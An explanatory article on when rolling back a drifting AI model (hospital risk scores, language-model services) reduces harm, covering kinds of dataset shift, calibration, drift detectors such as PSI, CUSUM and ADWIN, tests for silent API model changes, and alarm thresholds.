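# When rolling back a drifting AI model makes it safer, and when it does not

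## What a rollback restores and what it leaves unchanged

Rolling back an AI model means replacing the current version with an earlier one. Software engineers have long done this with ordinary programs, restoring the last good release when a new one causes problems and looking for the fault afterwards. Operators now do it with many kinds of models, including language models that serve the public and hospital risk scores, which estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate or die. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users. Operators usually roll back a model because of drift, a change over time in a deployed model's inputs, outputs or errors, and whether the rollback makes the system safer depends on what changed.

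A model version includes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and the preprocessing code that turns raw records into inputs. A language model also has written instructions that accompany each request, and a risk score has a decision threshold, such as the risk above which a ward receives an alert. These parts can change separately. For products built on language models, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists the provider's model version, the prompt templates, the retrieval pipeline (software that looks up documents for the model to use) and the document collection, any of which can alter behavior with no visible change to the product's own code. A rollback replaces only what the operator saved with the earlier version, and sometimes that is only the weights. Restoring old weights but keeping a new threshold creates a combination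 that perhaps nobody has tested. A rollback also doesn't restore last year's patient population or the laboratory feed that supplied last year's blood results.

### Fixed weights and moving services

The phrase "drifting model" can describe two different situations. In one, the weights stay fixed while the conditions around them change. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. All four got worse, although nobody changed their parameters, input definitions or thresholds. One of them, which estimated a ward patient's risk of transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, made 1.24 million predictions, and its decline was associated far more with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patient demographics. Because there was no update to undo, an operator could only have rolled back to a still older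 model, which would have received the same late and incomplete records.

In other cases, the service may change even though the world has not. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that providers of language models update weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address customers use to reach the model. Customers' software then gets less accurate answers, new refusals or output in a broken format. The practice is fairly common. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 such addresses every hour for more than four months, requesting a single token (a word or piece of a word) each time and recording the probabilities used to choose it. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 addresses. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might have expected to stay the same.

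Using the same dated model name does not guarantee the same behavior either. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founders' names and universities. It repeated the test a year later with identical prompts and the same dated model name, making 5,400 calls each time. The premium for founders with French names had disappeared, and the premium for an elite university had shrunk by about a fifth. Taken together, the nine effects measured differed significantly between the two dates (p = 0.005), although no single difference was significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The outputs alone are not enough to determine whether the provider changed how it served the model or replaced the model itself.

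When the service itself has changed, rolling it back is in principle the natural remedy, but usually the provider has to do it. Facchini audited four models in 2025. A year later, providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the access route the audit used. *Silent Updates* (2026) also points out that the model listed in a company's compliance documents may not be the one its users get, in which case "the earlier version" may not refer to a definite model.

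### Five kinds of change

Two examples are a hospital score like the one above, which estimates each ward patient's chance of needing intensive care within a day, and a language model that a shop uses to answer customers and pass difficult messages to staff. X is the input (the patient's record or the customer's message), and Y is the outcome (whether the patient is transferred to intensive care, or the right way to handle the message).

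| Change | Definition | Hospital score | Shop assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs, P(X), changes; P(Y given X) stays the same | The hospital opens a ward for older patients; a given record carries the same risk as before | Many customers ask about a new product line; the right answer to any given question is unchanged |
| Label shift | The frequency of outcomes, P(Y), changes; P(X given Y) stays the same | More patients need intensive care, and on paper they look as such patients always did | A larger share of messages needs a member of staff; messages of each type read as before |
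| Concept drift | The relation between X and Y itself changes | A new treatment lowers the risk that goes with the same vital signs | The shop shortens its refund period, so the same question has a new right answer |
| Data corruption | A fault upstream alters the recorded X; the world has not changed | A laboratory feed keeps repeating one stale value | A failed export leaves half the product pages blank |
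| Update regression | A new version of the model, or of the software around it, causes harm | A retrained score misses surgical patients whom its predecessor caught | A new model version refuses questions that its predecessor answered |

Real events often combine these types of drift. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals saw more patients with certain symptoms, which is a shift in frequencies, but the meaning of some findings also changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy opacities on a chest X-ray, which a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The formal definitions also overlap, because label shift changes P(Y given X), as a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. A change in that probability is therefore not enough to distinguish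 label shift from concept drift. The difference is that under label shift, the cases within each outcome look the same as before.

Rollback undoes the cause of a problem only when that cause is an update regression. After any of the other changes, the older version receives data from the same altered patients or the same broken feed as the current one. Rollback can still help after data corruption, though. A monitor that tracks only the error rate can misclassify corruption as concept drift, and an automatic system may then retrain the model on corrupted records. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) gives this problem as its main reason for having a rollback option. Restoring the old weights removes the damage from retraining, but the feed stays broken until somebody repairs it.

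### Calibration and ranking

A change in the world can spoil a score's probabilities while its ordering of patients survives. Statisticians call the ability to order cases discrimination. Its common measure, the c-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the event received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration is agreement between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should go on to need intensive care, and in general

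P(Y = 1 given a predicted risk of p) = p.

Halving every prediction of a well-calibrated risk score leaves the ranking of patients unchanged but makes the probabilities wrong. If a ward calls a doctor when the predicted risk reaches 10%, it will no longer call one for patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%. For this reason, Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Perioperative risk scores* that a well-calibrated model may be more useful in the clinic than a poorly calibrated one that ranks patients better.

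EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, became less well calibrated while still ranking patients about as well as before. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The c-statistic, which measures ranking, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only that would have missed the problem. The intensive-care score that Kopanitsa followed began its decline in the same way. In its first six months the c-statistic slipped from 0.82 to 0.81, but the calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls when predictions become too extreme, dropped from 1.01 to 0.88, and later to 0.71.

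Pure label shift always makes the probabilities from a previously correct score wrong but leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of the outcome are the odds in the whole ward multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's record. If only the ward's odds change, every patient's odds are multiplied by the same number, so arithmetic can correct the probabilities without any change to the model.

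### The comparison a rollback has to pass

Let H(v) be the expected harm from running version v on today's cases with today's stored data, over the period for which the decision will stand, and let C be the cost of switching. Rolling back is worth doing only if

H(older) + C < H(current),

and only if H(older) + C is also lower than the harm and cost of every other option. The operator can recalibrate, which means correcting the model's probabilities without retraining the rest of it. The operator can also retrain the model, hand the affected cases to people, or switch the model off.

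Sadeghian and colleagues use a similar ledger, which credits each correct prediction and subtracts a penalty for every retraining, alert and rollback. By default, the penalty for a rollback is a fifth of that for a retraining, since a rollback needs deployment work but no new training. If a retraining counts as much as 500 wrong predictions, a rollback counts as much as 100, so the older version has to prevent more than 100 errors for the switch to be worthwhile. Their experiments weight all errors equally, but a hospital would not, because missing a patient's deterioration is generally worse than raising a needless alert. With unequal weights, the version that makes fewer errors can still be the more harmful one.

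A rollback has serious alternatives, including revising the model, training it further and switching it off. Researchers dealt with EuroSCORE's inflated predictions by modifying its variables, and the resulting EuroSCORE II was much better calibrated, Bedford and colleagues report. A surgical unit that rolled back from EuroSCORE II to the original would bring back the overestimates. Across seven Toronto hospitals and 143,049 patients, further training in response to detected drift improved a model's performance during the pandemic, according to *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used early-warning system, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* leaves open whether the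 model had become less accurate or the hospital was too overstretched to use even accurate alerts, but an older model would have been an unlikely remedy for either problem.

### Why "it worked before" is not enough

A rollback makes a model safer if the older version would do less harm on today's cases than the current one. The older version's good record is the natural argument for restoring it, but that record measures harm on earlier cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* measured the change in performance over time for a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019, using a 10% risk threshold. Per 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than its earlier performance would have suggested.

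Using the score can make an older version's record obsolete. Suppose doctors respond to the hospital's alerts by treating high-risk patients early, and some of those patients never need intensive care. They then count as false alarms, even though the prediction led to the good outcome. Van Calster and colleagues note that a model's predictions rest on data from before anyone acted on them, and that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. The older version's good record may come from a ward that had no score.

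Rolling back an update that caused a real regression can still lose more than it restores, because the new version may have improved more elsewhere. Researchers measure the harm by counting negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in language tasks after even the slightest changes to training. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them for updates of several open-weight language models. From Google's Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, accuracy on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, rose by 14.2 percentage points, but Gemma 2 got 217 (24.7%) of the 880 questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly wrong. A full rollback would help a user who depended on those 217 answers, but the net gain implies that it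 would also give up about 640 correct answers to questions that the old model had missed.

A partial rollback, which sends only suspect cases to the old model, can still lower accuracy. Sheng and Lu tested this on three pairs of models and tasks, with the old model handling the 10% of cases that had the highest estimated risk of a flip. When the risk estimates compared the two versions, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on one pair, did not change on another and rose by 1.8 points on the third. They picked the risk signals after seeing the results, so an operator who has to choose in advance should probably expect to do worse.

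### Early and late rollback

The comparison is far easier while the new version is still on trial. Many operators introduce a new version through a canary release, which gives it a small share of traffic before it gets the rest. Abandoning the new version during this trial is an early rollback. The older version is still running, or at least loaded, and both versions can score the same live cases, so the operator can directly measure how the older version performs on today's population.

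The system that Sadeghian and colleagues built first gives a retrained model a fifth of the cases. If the model does acceptably, it receives all of them, while the older model continues in shadow, scoring live cases without anyone acting on its answers. The system rolls back if the new model's accuracy falls below the old one's by more than a set margin, if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common outcome, or if the input data look corrupt. This is a fair test of which version is better, but the better version may still be poor. An early rollback returns the operator to the older model, whose decline prompted the retraining.

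A late rollback returns to a version that left service months ago and has no results on current cases. Its preprocessing may require fields that the hospital no longer records, and the provider may have withdrawn it. Before relying on the old version, the operator has to gather the missing evidence, for instance by shadow scoring it, which means running it on current cases without using its outputs. In the meantime, the current version keeps running or something else takes its place.

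Most of the evidence on rollback comes from early rollbacks, made while the new model is still on trial. In the system of Sadeghian and colleagues, for example, a rollback can happen only during the trial. Once a new model passes, it replaces the old one, and the system has no way to restore the old model. Their results therefore bear on whether to abandon a new model in its first days. A hospital considering a return to last year's score would need to test that score separately on this year's patients.

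## Measuring drift in inputs, outputs and errors

An operator can look for drift in a model's inputs, outputs and errors. Inputs and outputs are available as soon as the model answers, but errors appear only after the label delay, the wait between a prediction and learning the true outcome. With the hospital score, staff have to wait a full day to learn that a patient did not need intensive care. If the score predicted death within a year, they would have to wait a year to learn that a patient had survived. For the shop's assistant, the wait may never end, because a customer who gets a wrong answer often leaves without reporting it. To find those errors, somebody has to read the conversation and judge it.

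The early signals are also weaker evidence. A change in the inputs shows that the model now works on different cases, and a change in the outputs shows that it gives different answers, but neither shows that the answers have become worse.

### Harmless input changes and invisible harmful ones

Suppose each patient on the ward has either a stable or an unstable record. The true risk of needing intensive care is 2% with a stable record and 20% with an unstable one. The score predicts these risks exactly, and the ward gets an alert when the predicted risk reaches 10%. An error is either an alert for a patient who stays on the ward or a transfer without an alert.

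| Situation | Share of unstable records | Average predicted risk | True risk with an unstable record | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 3.8% | 20% | 9.8% |
| The ward admits sicker patients | 40% | 9.2% | 20% | 33.2% |
| A new treatment works | 10% | 3.8% | 5% | 11.3% |

When the ward admits sicker patients, the inputs, outputs and error rate all change sharply, but every predicted risk is still correct. The error rate more than triples only because outcomes are harder to predict for patients at 20% risk than for those at 2%. With the new treatment, the inputs and outputs stay the same and the error rate barely changes. But the score now overstates the risk of unstable patients fourfold, and every alert sends a doctor to a patient whose true risk is below the threshold. Once outcomes are known, a calibration check easily finds the problem, because only 5% of the patients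 with a predicted risk of 20% go to intensive care.

In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) state that no method can detect concept drift without labels if the drift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. They also describe a model that classifies skin lesions in a clinic where the age mix of patients varies through the day. This variation is harmless because the model learned from patients of all ages, but a strict test would find a difference in almost every batch. They propose telling the detector which changes to expect, so that it responds only to differences that the age mix cannot explain.

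Outputs add some information. Cobb and Van Looveren note that the model's predictions are suitable to monitor if the operator can assume pure label shift. To measure the model's confidence, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, track the average entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p over the possible answers, which rises as the model becomes less sure. But a model can be confidently wrong, and in the treatment example the entropy would not change.

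For errors, Lamaakal and colleagues track the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the treatment example, the same calculation with predicted risks gives only 1.5 percentage points, because the 15-point gap affects a tenth of the patients. An operator should therefore check the gap in each group as well as the average.

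### Comparing old data with new

To compare old and new data, the operator usually chooses a reference batch and a recent batch, reduces each case to something comparable, computes a statistic for the difference, and checks it against a threshold. The statistics differ mainly in how much of the data they use.

The population stability index comes from credit scoring and handles one variable at a time. The operator divides the variable into k bins and finds the share of cases in each bin, qⱼ in the reference data and Pⱼ in the recent data. Then

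PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ).

When the ward admits sicker patients, the index is 0.3 × ln 4 + (−0.3) × ln(2/3), or about 0.54. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) reports a common rule of thumb that treats 0.25 or more as a substantial change, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the threshold at 0.2. Both thresholds would flag this harmless change but miss the new treatment, for which the index is zero.

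The rules of thumb also ignore sample size. With ten bins and 100 patients in each batch, chance alone produces an average index of nearly 0.2, but with 10,000 patients in each it produces about 0.002. The review cites work that replaces the fixed thresholds with ones derived from a chi-square distribution, which account for the number of cases. It also warns that the index becomes infinite when a category appears in one batch but not the other, as would happen if the laboratory introduced a new code.

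The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance needs no bins. Let F(x) be the share of cases with a value of at most x. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves,

D = maxₓ |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|.

In the example, 90% of patients had a predicted risk of at most 2% before the change and 60% did afterwards, so D is 0.3. The p-value for D is the probability of a gap at least that large if both batches came from the same distribution. With 100,000 patients in each batch, even a distance of 0.007 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so a small p-value doesn't show that the change is large.

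The test covers one variable, and a patient's record may have fifty. Testing each at the 5% level would raise two or three false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *You've Changed*, where they used the test to tell language models apart by features of their text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They describe the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, and Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of independent tests into one. Even with these methods, single-variable tests can miss a change in how variables relate to each other. For example, high heart rates and low blood pressures may each stay as common as before but start to occur in the same patients.

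Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole records. It needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures the similarity of two cases, and it asks whether cases resemble others in their own batch more than cases in the other batch:

MMD² = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2 E[k(old, new)].

If similarity is 1 for two records of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the statistic for the ward's change is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. To test whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the operator pools the two batches, splits them again at random and recomputes the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original one.

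The result depends on the choice of kernel. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that pixel-by-pixel distance between images has little to do with what the images show, so operators usually compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses internally to represent each case. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, averaged the embeddings of each batch of 16 images and measured how far that average was from the average for the training data, which turned a stream of images into a series of numbers. Comparing embeddings can miss drift if the network has learned to discard the detail that now matters.

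An operator can also train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of the cases from each batch for training and the other half for testing. If the classifier does better than chance on the test half, the two batches differ. On the ward, with equal numbers of old and new cases, the best possible classifier would call every unstable record new and be right 65% of the time. The operator can then read the cases that the classifier most confidently calls new to help diagnose the shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared detectors on several datasets and found that this kind of classifier helped to characterize a shift and to judge whether it was harmful. For detection alone, the best method was to run two-sample tests on data condensed by an already trained classifier. High accuracy does not show that a shift is harmful, because a classifier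 could separate the batches perfectly if the hospital had merely started to record temperature to one more decimal place.

### Detectors that run continuously

Batch comparisons suit inputs and outputs. Errors arrive one by one, so operators more often track them with detectors that update after every result. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet, 2017) gives the formulas for the main detectors.

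CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses until together they become convincing:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − δ), starting from g₀ = 0, with an alarm when gₜ > λ.

Suppose the ward checks 100 predictions a week, the normal error rate is 10%, and the underlying rate rises to 15% after week 5. Let xₜ be the week's error rate minus 10 percentage points. The allowance δ is 2.5 points, half the 5-point rise the operator wants to detect, and the threshold λ is 8 points. Each week the operator adds xₜ − δ, which is the error rate minus 12.5 points, to the running sum and resets the sum to zero if it is negative.

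| Week | Error rate (%) | Error rate − 12.5 | Running sum g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 13 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 17 | +4.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 14 | +1.5 | 9.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fourth week after the change, plus the label delay. No single week's error rate would have been convincing evidence of a change. Week 7 was no worse than week 2, and a rule that required an error rate three standard errors above normal (19% with 100 predictions) would not have triggered in any week. A smaller δ gives a faster alarm but more false ones, and a larger λ gives fewer false alarms but may miss real changes.

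Operators who do not know the normal rate can use a variant called Page–Hinkley, which replaces the fixed 10% with the average of the series so far, x̄. The sum m_T = Σ (xₜ − x̄ − δ) can fall below zero, and the alarm triggers when it rises more than λ above its lowest point. Because recent bad weeks also raise the average, a slow decline is harder to detect.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the overall error rate pₜ after t predictions and its standard deviation sₜ = √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)/t). It stores their values from when pₜ + sₜ was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when pₜ + sₜ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) explains that the warning is the signal to start training a replacement while the old model stays in use.

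A long stable period makes DDM slower to detect a rise in errors, because pₜ averages over all predictions since the last reset. After 1,000 predictions with 10% errors, a rise to 15% triggers the alarm after about 700 more predictions, ignoring chance fluctuations. After 10,000 predictions with 10% errors, the same rise takes about 1,400 more to trigger it.

ADWIN avoids this by changing how much history it keeps. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that nobody has to guess in advance how fast the world will change. It keeps a window of the n most recent results and considers the ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by at least

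ε = √((1/2m) ln(4n/δ)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

it declares drift and drops the oldest results until no cut shows a significant difference. Here δ is the risk of a false alarm that the operator accepts. In return the method offers guaranteed limits on false alarms and missed changes, but the guarantee is expensive. With δ at 5%, this formula needs about 5,500 results on each side of the cut to confirm a rise from 10% to 15%. Practical versions use a tighter bound that takes the variance into account.

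The drift detectors DDM and ADWIN come from research on models that retrain easily and automatically. After an alarm, they reset and use the new error rate as the baseline, so a model can get worse in several steps, with each step measured only against the one before. ADWIN also raises an alarm when errors fall. An operator considering a rollback should therefore keep the original baseline alongside the detector. Frequent checking with an ordinary statistical test also produces more false alarms.

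All of these detectors need a steady supply of outcomes. When people can supply the labels, the operator can shorten the wait by having staff judge a random sample of recent cases. Lamaakal and colleagues add a safety margin to the error rate in such a sample to get an upper limit on the current error rate. With 200 labels and a single check, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of almost 9 points at 95% confidence, so an operator who found 20 errors could conclude at that confidence only that the true rate is below about 19%. The sample has to be random, because a shop that graded only the conversations behind complaints would greatly overestimate its assistant's error rate. Sampling does not remove the delay for outcomes such as death within a year.

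### Fixed prompts and graded samples for language models

Two answers to the same customer can differ in almost every word and both be right, and the same model may produce both. This makes an error rate hard to define. The simplest response is to send the same set of prompts at regular intervals and record only the type of outcome, for example whether the assistant answered, declined or passed the message to staff. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines drift between versions t and t+1 as

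D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where gₜ(x) is the type of outcome that version t gives for request x. If 60 of 1,000 stored messages get a different type of outcome, D is 6%. The measure misses an assistant that still answers but now quotes the wrong refund period, so *RADE* pairs it with scoring of the answers.

A difference of 6% may also be mostly noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites earlier tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A real difference may be an improvement. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined 40 changes in benchmark scores between successive releases of open chat models. Scores moved by 8 points on average, compared with about 2 expected from chance, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse.

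Graded samples measure changes in the content of answers. A person or a second language model scores each answer against written criteria, and the operator compares average scores over time. Kaplan's study is unusual in measuring how accurate this procedure is. It used 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. Another model classified the answers. To measure the noise, Kaplan put the full set of questions to every model twice. Across 40 model configurations, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in two cases, the number expected by chance.

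The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than using a better classifier, but detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. The 30 questions could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that almost always answered well, but only shifts of 6.5 to 11 points in models with more variable answers. For a team that grades a few dozen conversations a month, a change of 5 points is weak evidence of drift.

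Kaplan then deliberately created drift by training an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its share of acceptable answers on the 30 questions was 1.2 points lower than that of a copy trained on correct advice, well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. An operator who tests with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money could deploy a badly changed model without noticing. In a preliminary run that covered seven traits, the overall score had not moved either, because only some of the traits had changed.

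*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a commercial model's behavior changed between two rounds of testing under the same model name, although Anthropic promises in its documentation not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. One component of the measured bias halved, while another stayed the same. The model had also begun to reason before every answer, whereas in June it had done so for 59% of answers. A single summary figure could have hidden these details, so an operator is better off tracking several specific behaviors and recording the date and settings of every test.

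The judge can drift too. Constant biases in a judge do little harm, because they mostly cancel when it grades both the earlier and the later answers. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate other agents, then repeated the experiment a month later with the same protocol and the same dated model name. The effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May but was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to a silent update, although identical zeros would also fit a technical fault. An operator who saw only the grades would have blamed the model under test. Operators can guard against this mistake by keeping the old answers and having the current judge grade them again.

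### Testing whether the model behind a service has changed

Customers of a language model often just want to know whether they are still getting the same model. They can't find out from providers' documentation. *Silent Updates* scored nine providers and found that all publish version names, but none lets an outsider verify which model is answering. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. Six of the nine providers also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage customers from checking.

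Statisticians call this a two-sample problem. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare answers to the same prompts from a reference model and from the service. The kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character. If the models are the same, an answer from the service should match reference answers about as often as reference answers match one another.

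Gao and colleagues first tried the method on known changes, using 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage and an average of ten answers per prompt. These were the kinds of changes providers make, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save money or adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test detected them with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected training on computer code from its effect on the Wikipedia passages, so the prompts don't have to match the change. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

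A closed model has no published weights, so the reference has to be a set of answers that the customer saved earlier. A customer who starts saving them after noticing a problem is too late. Passing the test is also only weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the method to resellers of model access, warns that the method checks only the prompts sampled and cannot certify that a service is faithful.

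Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x" as a single-token query. It then averages the absolute change in each token's mean log probability and calculates a p-value by random shuffling. In trials on deliberately altered models, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, returned the log probabilities.

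Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by looking for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, where a model chooses its most likely token, nearly every prompt gives the same first token each time. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding and server load can change which one is chosen, so the answers vary. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie and the variation stops. The procedure is to send many short random prompts three times each, keep up to five that give varying answers, record 50 answers to each as a reference, and later compare three new answers to each with that reference.

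Daily monitoring of 53 services for 23 days found eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, showing that the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers would have had to investigate the others further.

Extreme sensitivity in a test is not always useful, since one step of training is unlikely to matter to any customer. The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) proposes a more practical test, which compares scores for a chosen behavior and lets the user set how much change to tolerate.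 A sensible arrangement is to run a cheap test continuously and grade a sample of answers whenever it detects a change.

### What no drift statistic measures

Every method in this section compares the current service with the same service at an earlier time. A rollback decision instead requires comparing H(older) and H(current), the expected harm of the two versions on today's cases. Error monitoring can estimate H(current), but input and output statistics do not estimate either quantity. The number of errors the older version would make now cannot be inferred from the current model's results.

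In the CUSUM example, the ward knows that its error rate has risen from 10% to about 15%. If a bad update caused the rise, the previous version might still have a 10% error rate. If a new treatment caused it, the previous version's error rate might be 15%, or it might be 25% because that version learned from even earlier patients. The error series would look the same in each case, so more weeks of data would not help the ward tell them apart.

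Stored answers to a fixed prompt set give the closest comparison between versions, because both versions answered the same prompts and graders can score both sets of answers. But they show only how the older version handled questions from when the set was assembled, perhaps a year ago. If a shop has changed its refund period since then, some answers that earned full marks are now wrong.

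## Setting the alarm: false alarms, missed drift and delay

The operator turns a drift statistic into an alarm by choosing a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, which are alarms when no harmful change has occurred, but it also delays real alarms and may miss a short episode of drift that ends before there is enough evidence to trigger one. Reducing all three problems at once takes more data or a better statistic.

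### Average run length

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the average number of checks until the first alarm when nothing has changed. *CHASM* (2026), a paper on finding changes in streams of data, pairs it with the expected detection delay, the average time between a change and the alarm. If every check has the same independent chance α of a false alarm, the average run length is 1/α. An average run length of 100 therefore corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, as *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes.

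The ward in the CUSUM example checks 100 predictions a week and normally finds about 10 errors. Suppose it uses a simpler rule and raises an alarm whenever the errors in a single week reach a fixed number. The binomial distribution gives these results for a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%:

| Errors needed for an alarm | Average run length with no change | Average delay after the rise | Chance of no alarm in the first four weeks |
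|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 14 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 4% |
| 17 | 49 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 20% |
| 19 | 218 weeks | 6.1 weeks | 49% |

Raising the threshold from 15 errors to 19 cuts false alarms from almost four a year to about one every four years, but a rise that lasts only a month then has an almost even chance of going undetected. CUSUM detects a rise sooner from the same data because it adds up weak evidence from several weeks. By a standard approximation, the settings in the earlier example also give roughly one false alarm every four years, but the average delay is about four weeks instead of six.

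An average run length means little without its unit. The intensive-care score that Kopanitsa followed made 1.24 million predictions. With an average run length of 10,000, a detector that checked after each prediction and restarted after every alarm would have raised about 124 false alarms.

The average also does not show when false alarms come. A detector that raises one on the first day half of the time, and after 2,000 days the other half, has an average run length of about 1,000 days. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) warns that a limit on the average alone permits such early false alarms. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two alternatives, which limit the probability of a false alarm either before a chosen date or over the entire life of the detector. Controlling a probability instead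 of an average often lengthens the delay, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

A guaranteed average run length also covers only the first false alarm. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) replayed detectors with such a guarantee on recorded data from models that adapt themselves during use. On 135 runs with clean data, one detector raised at least 193 alarms in every run, with a median of 320. The models' adaptation had probably broken the statistical assumptions behind the guarantee. An operator should therefore count a detector's alarms on data known to be clean before relying on its guarantee.

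### Many tests, every day

With 14 independent variables, each tested separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm a day is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 51%,

and the average run length is about two days. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.05/14, or 0.0036, which brings the daily chance down to 4.9%. But the operator repeats the tests every day. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 78%, and a year would bring about 18 of them. To have only one a year, the operator would need a level of about 0.0002 for each test.

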